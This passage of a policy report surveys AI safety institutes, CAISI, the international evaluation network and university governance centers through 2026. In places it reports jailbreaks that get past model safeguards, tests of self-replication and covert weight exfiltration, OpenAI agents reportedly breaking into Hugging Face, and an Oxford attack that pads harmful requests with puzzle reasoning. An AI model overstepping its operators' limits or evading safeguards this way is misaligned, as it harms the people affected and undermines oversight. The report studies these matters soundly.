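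None of these stages gives the probability of an attack. AISI planned to compare its tasks with human performance, and to compare novices who had an AI model with novices who had only the internet, much as RAND did for biological attacks. To estimate the expected damage from such comparisons, an official would also need to know how many people would attempt an attack and how well their targets could defend themselves.

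### What AISI has published

The AI Security Institute published its first results from tests it ran in April 2024 on publicly available models. It reported that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards, worked on them. Some models also supplied knowledge that could be used for harm as well as good. By November 2024, according to Ilott and Leung, staff had evaluated 16 models.

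Later work moved from chatbots to agents, which can carry out tasks on their own. AISI researchers used AgentHarm, a set of tests published at a machine learning conference in 2025, and found that leading models were surprisingly likely to carry out malicious tasks even without a jailbreak. Simple jailbreaks made the models more compliant and left them able to complete harmful tasks with several steps. Another team built 50 tasks to test whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. One of these, in which the system must smuggle out a model's weights unnoticed while doing legitimate work, also bears on the agenda item about securing model weights.

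Outsiders cannot use these publications to check whether a particular new model is safe. Ilott and Leung wrote that AISI never endorses a model's safety and cannot release all its results, some of which are sensitive. The research agenda omits the details of the work on dual-use science. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. This is good evidence that the tests find faults, but it does not show how many they miss.

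AISI's Control and Alignment teams study how to oversee AI systems whose goals may not match their developers' intentions. AISI also funds outside research and runs the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report.

The institute's most prominent publication of 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), gave its two directors' judgement rather than a test score. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors thought AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them, though they were highly uncertain. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

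Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. This is the clearest public case of "state awareness", since a head of government repeated both the institute's conclusion and its uncertainty. The letter's effect on policy is harder to establish. Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI the same day, but by early October he had already promised to put AI at the centre of the UK's G20 presidency (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

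### What depends on consent

AISI has no power to make a company hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release. The founding paper said that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions. The institute would depend on companies for access to their systems. The largest developers had promised the Taskforce early access, and officials hoped they would extend the promise to its successor.

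In late 2024, the government planned to give AISI a basis in law. Ilott and Leung called this critical to the institute's power and independence. Two years later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that AISI still had no legal power to compel companies to share models, and that only legislation could give it that power.

Companies benefit from cooperating because AISI's specialists look for weaknesses that developers would prefer to fix before criminals find them, and some of the information the specialists use is available only inside government. But AISI has a conflict of interest, whether or not it has ever softened a finding, because it needs companies' permission to test their next models and so has a reason to avoid offending them.

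In September 2026 access also turned out to depend on the US government. Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. In a letter that month, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the AI Security Institute said that Anthropic had given no organization outside the US access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

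Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days. That is also the interval between Politico's article and a Telegraph report that the White House had reversed its position, so the interruption itself may have been longer or shorter. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that AISI was testing the latest models and named one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he did not identify all the models or treat the access as permanent. He said that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

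In Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the minister compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate. Earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. AISI, by contrast, employs over a hundred technical experts but has no law to enforce against AI developers.

Narayan has resisted a bill devoted to frontier AI. He told an audience at the Labour Party conference that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted by Breese, thought this was overstated, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim but is unlikely to have committed a crime. Even if Narayan were right, copyright law would not help AISI inspect a model built in California.

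The government is instead considering changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the changes could cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and the danger of autonomous systems escaping human oversight. The stated aim is to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Nothing announced so far would give AISI the right to examine models before release.

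The same announcement includes a promise to support AI verification, meaning ways to check claims about how developers build and test their systems. This is closer to what Brundage and colleagues wanted in 2020 than to Dafoe's question about agreements between rivals. Ministers have not yet published the details, so it is only a mention so far.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. They propose that it help set standards for British companies that assess AI. The national accreditation service could then certify these companies, and government departments and operators of critical infrastructure could hire them. A developer that wanted to sell to these customers would have a commercial reason to accept outside assessment, although one with enough other business could still refuse. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the proposal would need a political decision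 to widen AISI's mandate, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff.

As of 30 November 2026, ministers were still relying on AI companies to cooperate voluntarily. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He also wanted an international agreement to let independent experts check how developers manage risks. AISI was due to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, but developers could ignore them unless governments wrote them into law.

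## The US institute and the international network

In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, the Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and helps industry write voluntary technical standards. It can't license AI models or stop their release, so the US institute, like AISI, began with no power over developers.

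According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the institute's early aims were to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and run a consortium on responsible development. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the institute's model testing as an attempt to mirror the safety institutes of the UK and the EU. The UK comparison is plausible because the UK's Taskforce was already at work by the summer of 2023, but the EU's AI Office did not open until 2024. A more direct origin is Biden's executive order on AI, which RAND helped draft and Biden signed days before the institute was announced.

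Paul Christiano, a co-author of one agenda document, the 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues on testing for extreme risks, became the institute's head of AI safety in 2024. The institute already existed, so his appointment doesn't explain its creation, but he joined early enough to influence which tests its staff built. In August 2024 the institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST also lists a joint test with AISI of a model that its developer had not yet released.

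### What the 2025 renaming changed

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced that he would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* sets out six tasks for the center. The table compares the main tasks with the institute's earlier work.

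| Work | Safety institute, 2023–25 | CAISI from June 2025 | Nearest agenda item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Yes | Yes | Testing for dangerous capabilities |
| Helping to write voluntary standards | Yes, including on transparency and reliability | Yes, mainly on security | Measuring capabilities, in part |
| Research on AI-generated images, audio and text | Yes | Not listed | None |
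| Assessing foreign models and the state of competition | Not a stated aim | Yes | Measuring capabilities; race dynamics, in part |
| Guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation | Not a stated aim | Yes | None |

Work on chemistry is one example of what survived the institute's renaming. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. It came from a partnership with the institute announced in February 2025, four months before the renaming, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average; the best scored about 67 per cent. Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. Scale's researchers wanted to know how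 much a model helps a novice, but accuracy scores cannot show that without a comparison group like the one in RAND's biological study.

Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. He did not list loss of control over AI systems, although the words "such as" allowed for other risks. He also did not list research on AI-generated content, for which the institute and its foreign partners had announced more than $11 million the year before.

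CAISI's assessment of foreign models resembles Dafoe's request that researchers measure each important country's progress. But Dafoe wanted these measurements partly to find out how dangerous a race would be, whereas CAISI's task is to report on competition and on the threat from adversaries' systems, including hidden "backdoors". This work has mostly meant studying Chinese models. CAISI evaluated several DeepSeek models in 2025 and, as NIST reports, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It has since assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

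In March 2026 CAISI also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, work out how to evaluate AI tools before and after agencies adopt them. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) describes measures of security, reliability and fitness for an agency's particular job. Reliability therefore became part of CAISI's work again, at least for systems the government itself uses.

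### Voluntary tests by a small office

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's instructions. Its staff had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers see what a model can do even where it would normally refuse. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the evaluations, and a committee called the TRAINS Taskforce collects their feedback.

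The timing owed a good deal to Anthropic's Mythos model. Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, reported that Mythos had alarmed banks and governments the month before, and that Anthropic considered it far ahead of other models in cybersecurity. She quoted Jessica Ji of CSET, who said that CAISI had fewer staff and less computing power than the companies whose models it tests.

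Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, less than GovAI spent in 2025. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the budget of the UK's AISI at eight times CAISI's, while Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, puts it at almost six times. The loan probably explains the difference. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

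CAISI meets the conditions for a mandate to test for dangerous capabilities, since it has a secretary's published instructions and money from Congress. But its tasks are not written into law, so a later secretary could change them as easily as Lutnick did. A bill before the House of Representatives in mid-2026, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the tasks into law and raise annual funding to $20 million. Two members of Congress had drafted a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, which would give CAISI $100 million and have it license private auditors. Developers of the most capable models would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's advice. The larger bill would partly fulfil the agenda item on independent audits, although Transformer gave it little chance of passing in the current Congress.

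CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. The head of NIST now also runs CAISI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, so the halt was either incomplete or began late in the month.

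The gap in publications makes CAISI's work hard to judge. Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to AISI in the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic released with new models, and none credited to CAISI. CAISI may have reported its own findings privately, but outsiders can read more about its assessments of Chinese models than about its assessments of the American models that most Americans use.

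### What went to the security agencies

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that gave other agencies the lead in testing AI for cyber risks. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* has the full text, which does not mention CAISI. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to consult NIST's parent department while they designed the following procedure:

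1. The three agencies develop secret tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
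4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can repair their defences first.

The order also required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and industry to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The lawyers Austin and Barsky (2026) saw the order as a notable shift for an administration that had preferred to leave AI alone.

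CAISI's 2025 instructions had already limited it to leading unclassified evaluations, so the order filled a gap in classified evaluations as well as creating a rival to CAISI. The agencies may use CAISI's existing tests, as Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out, but the NSA rather than CAISI now decides which models are dangerous enough for special treatment. The order covers only cyber capabilities. CAISI kept biological and chemical testing of commercial models and most of its work on foreign models.

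The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Later that month, an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

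De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may review such models before release, but wants published thresholds, fixed deadlines and someone accountable for the results. Her precedent is export control, under which officials used to publish the encryption key length that required a licence but kept their assessment methods secret. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a model's cyber capability, unlike key length, depends on how testers measure it. A public threshold would therefore mean little without some account of the test.

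The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Yet in the following weeks the Commerce Department used export-control law to take Anthropic's most advanced models offline for 19 days. This action is the closest the US government has come to using the power that Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023, but they wanted regulators to apply safety standards set in advance. CAISI had apparently tested one of the models a few days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. According to Transformer, CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers.

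In late September Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its six tasks stayed almost the same. He also created a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and gave it 120 days to recommend what the government should do. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and the reporting of hacks among the force's subjects, which overlap with CAISI's.

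Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer questions about it. Some critics fear that political advisers could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think that a small office might get more money and attention if it were closer to the president. Both could happen, and CAISI would still lack the protection of a statute.

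Loss of control has returned to CAISI's work. On 16 October, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, the agencies define a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break their operator's limits. The definition excludes cases where an attacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions. Under the guidance, companies should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their security. Dafoe had listed misaligned systems as a source of catastrophe in 2018, but the summer's incidents better explain why the guidance appeared that autumn.

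### New offices and networks of old ones

Other governments adopted the idea of a safety institute but did not always copy its structure. The first three institutes all had technical staff inside government, but several of the later ones do not fit that description well.

| Country | What the government did | Form |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Built a research team inside its technology department | New body |
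| US | Added an office to NIST | New body in an older agency |
| Japan | Added an institute to its Information-technology Promotion Agency, with a committee of ministries to coordinate policy | New body in an older agency, with some features of a network |
| South Korea | Added an institute to a state electronics research institute | New body in an older agency |
| Singapore | Gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Existing body with a new role |
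| Canada | Opened a small office and sent research to its National Research Council and the research charity CIFAR | Network |
| France | Joined existing state bodies for cybersecurity, computer science and testing, without creating a new legal entity | Network |
| India | Planned a hub with research spread among universities and other institutions | Network |

A new body has to recruit, so it can hire people from the community that wrote the research agendas. AISI hired Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving, and the US institute hired Christiano. A network costs less and can start sooner because its members already have laboratories and paid staff, but they also have their own research plans. A French metrology laboratory, for example, will probably extend its existing testing. An agenda item that no member already works on needs new funding or a coordinator who is unusually good at persuading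 members to take it up.

The difference matters less than it appears, because an office inside an older agency also inherits that agency's habits. NIST has long written voluntary standards, which helps explain why so much of the American output is guidance documents. A new body is not guaranteed influence either: the US institute had its own staff from the start, but the White House still gave the most sensitive cyber testing to the NSA.

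### The international network

The US Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Neither India nor CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the institutes, is a member. In its announcement of the meeting, NIST listed a joint mission statement, a statement on how to assess the risks of advanced AI, funding for research on AI-generated content, and the results of a first joint test.

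Specialists from the US, the UK and Singapore led that test. They used Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone could download, so they did not need a company's permission. The institutes tested its general academic knowledge, whether it invented details when answering from a supplied text, and its performance in several languages. Their main finding was that small differences in method, and in how each team had set up the model, changed the scores.

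Chance can produce sizeable differences too. Suppose a model would answer 70 per cent of all possible questions on a subject correctly, and two institutes each draw 200 questions of their own. The standard error of the gap between their scores is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 percentage points. About 19 times in 20, the gap would be nine points or less. One institute could therefore report 66 per cent and the other 74 without either having made a mistake. If a government had set its threshold for concern at 70 per cent, the two would disagree about whether the model had crossed it. In 2026 NIST published a paper arguing that evaluators should state explicitly which statistical model they use to analyse results, which would make such gaps easier to interpret.

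None of the three subjects in the joint test was a dangerous capability. The test was useful practice, because institutes that cannot agree on a score for general knowledge are unlikely to agree on one for bioweapons.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The group's aims had also narrowed, and members now concentrate on how to measure AI systems, which Dafoe had put first among the technical questions, and much less on what governments should do about the results.

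### How much the members share

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announces the network's first guidance on good practice, which is the best evidence that the network has spread a common method. Members completed the guidance around a July meeting in Seoul, where they compared software and discussed the problems of testing agents. Representatives of industry and civil society also attended. Some governments already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, so the common method includes shared software as well as written guidance.

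Most accounts of this progress come from the members themselves, and they differ. The AI Security Institute describes an effort to build consensus among institutes, while NIST wrote that the preliminary consensus in San Diego reflected many of CAISI's own projects, including its draft guidance on automated tests. Both could be true, since the two institutes with the longest experience of testing would naturally supply much of the text. The ten members would still have a common method, but it would have come mainly from two of them.

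One argument that members share little beyond a label is that they use test results differently. The EU's AI Office can require a company to reduce a risk, while AISI and CAISI can only advise, and a network of university laboratories may have no minister to report its findings to. One of CAISI's six tasks is to guard against unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology, yet the EU, which has the most extensive regulation, is also a member. The members can agree on how to score a model because the agreement does not commit them to a view on what score is too high.

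A common method would be more useful if several institutes used it on the same unreleased model and compared their results. The UK and the US have come closest to this, running joint tests both before and after the US institute was renamed. But although British testers had helped write the network's guidance and were coordinating its work, membership in the network gave them no right to see the models that the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold in September 2026.

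## Frontier-risk programmes at university centers

A university research center can study AI and publish its findings without permission from a minister or an AI company, but it needs its university's approval to hire people and accept grants. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), where GovAI began, spent its last four years in dispute with the university over both.

### Why Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

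The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 with enough money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, to last three years. It had around 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the pandemic. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, froze the institute's fundraising and hiring. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the university closed the institute on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty.

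Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first recruits, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that after the funder and the university had both approved a small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into the institute's account. Senior appointments from outside philosophy were nearly impossible. Much of the £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy awarded in 2018 went unspent because the faculty could not handle enough appointments and then stopped them.

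The delays also affected work that outsiders could have used. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the researcher Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project during the first wave of COVID-19 and wanted to extend it worldwide. A donor offered the money, but the expansion never happened because the university would have found it too difficult to accept a grant that paid for outside software engineers.

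The university told Ough only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research. Bostrom said officials had told him they lacked the capacity to manage FHI. Others described FHI as tiresome to deal with. Its staff used Gmail instead of the university's system, travelled without risk assessments, and left the faculty to pay for a guest's SIM card. These were small offences, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who once worked there, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". FHI had also outgrown the faculty, and most of its researchers were not philosophers.

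In January 2023 the university suspended Bostrom over a 1996 email containing racist statements, for which he had apologised. It reinstated him that August after concluding that he did not hold racist views. He says the university told him the email played no part in the closure. The email cannot have caused the hiring freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public.

Sandberg accepts part of the blame, writing that FHI put too little effort into university politics and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's scheme for young researchers, made a similar complaint when he resigned in 2021, saying that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional group in the same faculty, was still open when Ough's article appeared in November 2024. A center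 could therefore survive under the faculty's rules, at least if it produced ordinary philosophy papers and kept on good terms with its hosts.

The governance researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) left Oxford in 2021, when the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) became a nonprofit. Anders Sandberg, a former FHI researcher, says they wanted to escape the Faculty of Philosophy's restrictions. GovAI's own account is consistent with this.

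Some of these people now have ties to another Oxford group, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which lists the philosopher Toby Ord as a senior researcher, Ben Garfinkel as a postdoctoral researcher and Dafoe as a visiting fellow. The initiative belongs to the Oxford Martin School, which James Martin also funded and which supplied about 60 per cent of FHI's money up to 2016.

### The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative

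The initiative was active by 2024 under Robert Trager. He now leads it with Osborne and is also GovAI's international governance lead, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Robert Trager* page. In April 2026 the staff page listed 61 people. Ten were directors, researchers and a manager, 14 were doctoral students, and 25 were research affiliates, many of whom worked elsewhere. The rest were visiting fellows, advisers and academics from other departments. The core staff of directors, researchers and the manager is about a quarter the size of GovAI's, and Garfinkel belongs to both.

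The table shows the main streams in August 2026, when the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also listed a lab for AI diplomacy.

| Stream | Example of work in the area | Nearest agenda item |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Risk management at AI companies, and technical standards | Criteria for acceptable risk |
| International | Sharing AI's benefits, reducing its risks and preventing war | Verification of agreements; redistribution, in part |
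| China | A 2025 workshop in Shanghai, with Tsinghua University and others, on warning signs of AI emergencies | None |
| Technical | How much access outside evaluators need to a model | Independent audits |
| Hardware | Computer designs that could help verify how AI systems behave | Verification of agreements |

In 2024 the initiative also listed the social impact of new technologies as a research area. By August 2026 the website's menu no longer listed it, although researchers still publish on the subject. The Oxford Martin School lists papers on unequal access to AI agents and on "token taxes" as a way to reduce economic risks. Both are closer to Dafoe's questions about redistribution than anything in AISI's remit is.

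Universities can award doctorates, which think tanks normally cannot. In *Welcome to the AIGI Year-End Newsletter* (2024), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said it expected to fund seven doctoral students a year, and the first seven started in autumn 2025. At the £40,000 a year per student assumed earlier, three cohorts of seven would cost £840,000 a year, about four fifths of the yearly income from the 2025 grant. The initiative will therefore probably need more money or smaller cohorts later on.

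The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative encourages applicants to read *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* before they draft a research proposal. This is an unusually direct way for an agenda to influence research topics. But the initiative describes the paper as its own, and Ben Bucknall, who co-wrote it, is one of the initiative's doctoral students, so this doesn't show that the agenda persuaded an outside organization.

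The recruits also bring methods from other disciplines. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025), two new postdoctoral researchers came from mathematics and quantum research: Rivka Mitchell had written a mathematics thesis on random graphs, and Isaac Friend had worked on causation in quantum networks. The Department of Engineering Science helps host the technical programme, which probably makes such appointments easier than they were for FHI in a philosophy faculty.

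Researchers paid by universities can also publish results that embarrass AI companies. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and earlier work had suggested that this helped them refuse dangerous requests. Oxford researchers found that it could instead make them easier to manipulate into complying. When they added long sequences of harmless puzzle reasoning to harmful requests, the requests got past the safeguards of models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic in 94 to 100 per cent of attempts on a standard set of tests.

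The researchers did not need the companies' consent, because anyone could use the models. A university group can publish its findings more freely than AISI can, but it usually has to wait until a model is in use.

### Two outputs on agreements between states

In 2018 Dafoe asked whether states could verify compliance with a common safety policy. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question in detail, examining whether each side could check the other's compliance under five families of agreement. Ben Harack, a doctoral student at Oxford, led the work, and Miles Brundage was among his 26 co-authors.

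They deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that:

- developers can train large models across many small data centers, so inspectors cannot look only at the big ones;
- better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computing power can do;
- armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work;
- a treaty may need to cover even that secret work.

A method that works under all four assumptions should also work in easier conditions. The last two assumptions create the main political difficulty, because the information that would prove a state's compliance might also expose its secrets.

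Harack and colleagues concentrate on specialised AI chips because physical objects are easier to control than data or algorithms. In one of their schemes, states would install hardware in data centers solely to help verify what the chips do. They would also build a separate data center that both sides had inspected and trusted. It could run checks on sensitive information without revealing it to the other side.

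The table simplifies their conclusions.

| Agreement | Verifiable now? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect AI emergencies and respond to them | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centers | No | Yes |
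| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

The most useful finding is the change in the fourth row. Dafoe had thought AI was an unpromising subject for agreement because verification was poor. Harack and colleagues suggest that engineering could remove much of that obstacle for data centers. Their forecast depends on governments paying for equipment that nobody has installed at scale. Weapons remain hard to verify because they move around and few states would let a rival inspect them.

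Harack has since helped to found the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab*, which will try to design some of the equipment. The lab brings together specialists in computer architecture and AI governance, and planned to publish its first design in late 2026. It does not count as a separate programme on the four-grade scale until it has at least two outputs.

The second output deals with countries that cannot build the most capable models alone. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that the US controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. Other countries can rely on American or Chinese systems, but the owners might restrict or withdraw them. Countries that use less AI to avoid this risk may fall behind economically and militarily.

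Abecassis and colleagues propose that mid-sized economies build frontier models together, much as European countries built aircraft together through Airbus. The partners would share data centers and data, attract researchers home, and concentrate on reliable systems for industries that need them. Harack and colleagues consider agreements to pool resources, such as this one, verifiable today. Abecassis and colleagues think the computing power already planned or within reach is probably enough to produce a frontier model within a few years, though keeping up would probably take much more investment.

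The blueprint's case on talent is weaker than it looks. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as having ties to countries other than the US and China, but that includes anyone who comes from such a country. A French scientist who has worked in California for 20 years would be counted and might have no wish to move. The blueprint also raises Dafoe's question about races, because another frontier developer might reduce dependence on the US but add to the competition.

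The interruption to AISI's access in September 2026, ten months after the blueprint came out, strengthened the argument about dependence.

### Cambridge and Berkeley

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened in 2012. Ó hÉigeartaigh, then FHI's administrator, became its founding executive director. Sandberg calls it and FHI siblings that took different approaches to similar questions. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence followed in 2016 with a £10 million grant. Ó hÉigeartaigh later led AI: Futures and Responsibility, a joint programme of the two Cambridge centers.

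The Cambridge researchers helped write agenda documents as well as using them. Shahar Avin, of the existential risk center, was second author of the 2020 report that called for a task force on independent audits. The center predates Dafoe's agenda by six years, so the agenda can't have prompted its creation. Both originated among people associated with FHI.

Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity opened in 2015 with money from the Hewlett Foundation. Its researchers came to frontier AI through security and technical standards. One of their main products is a risk-management profile, a set of practices developers can follow to identify, analyse and reduce the risks of a general-purpose model. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is version 1.1 of the profile. It was published with a quick guide,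 a retrospective trial of the guidance, and a document matching it to other standards and regulations.

The profile is part of the same effort as NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. In a Tech Policy Press article, *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, the Berkeley team asked governments to develop standards that include criteria for unacceptable risk. The team wanted these standards to be mandatory and regulators to be strong enough to enforce them. This overlaps with the item on acceptable risk that Ziosi and colleagues set out in 2026, but the Berkeley team began its work earlier and can't have taken the idea from them.

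In February 2026 the Berkeley center published a 67-page companion profile for AI agents, which can set intermediate goals and make decisions on their own. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) names six authors, five of whom had also worked on version 1.1, according to the list in CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*. With a stable team and several related outputs, this work counts as a programme. The retrospective trial shows that the guidance can be applied to real models, but a developer choosing to use it would be better evidence of influence.

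### From research to rules

Marta Ziosi's work on the EU's Code of Practice is the best-documented case of a university researcher helping to make policy. She became a vice-chair for the Code in 2024 while a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford. Researchers at Oxford also compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with leading companies' existing commitments, which helps in judging whether a requirement is realistic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google later signed the finished Code.

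Ziosi's role is stronger evidence of influence than a citation would be, but it does not show which clauses came from her or her colleagues. She now leads the Oxford initiative's work on risk management and technical standards, including questions the Code did not resolve.

A case from July 2026 is much weaker. Trager and Amro Awad, an Oxford engineer, told members of Parliament that the UK could not rely on continued access to the most advanced AI. The next day the Commons science committee published a report with a similar warning. In *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*, Oxford's Department of Engineering Science says the committee's conclusions "closely echo" the Oxford research.

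The committee could not have based its report on a briefing held the day before publication. Its members may have read earlier Oxford work, but they also had a more immediate reason for concern. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reported that the committee pointed to recent American restrictions as a sign that foreign powers could cut off key technologies. Without evidence that the committee used the earlier Oxford research, the similarity between them does not establish influence.

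### Slow research and future staff

Critics often complain that academic work on AI arrives too late to be useful. Doctorates take years, and philosophy faculties reward papers in prestigious journals more than quick advice. Even work done quickly is soon out of date. The Oxford researchers, for example, announced their attack on reasoning models in late 2025, and within a year developers had replaced the models the researchers had tested.

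Centers have partly adapted to the slow pace of academic publishing. Oxford publishes many reports itself without waiting for a journal, and Berkeley issues updated versions of its guidance. Some academic work is also ahead of government action. Harack and colleagues, for example, have studied treaties that no governments are yet negotiating.

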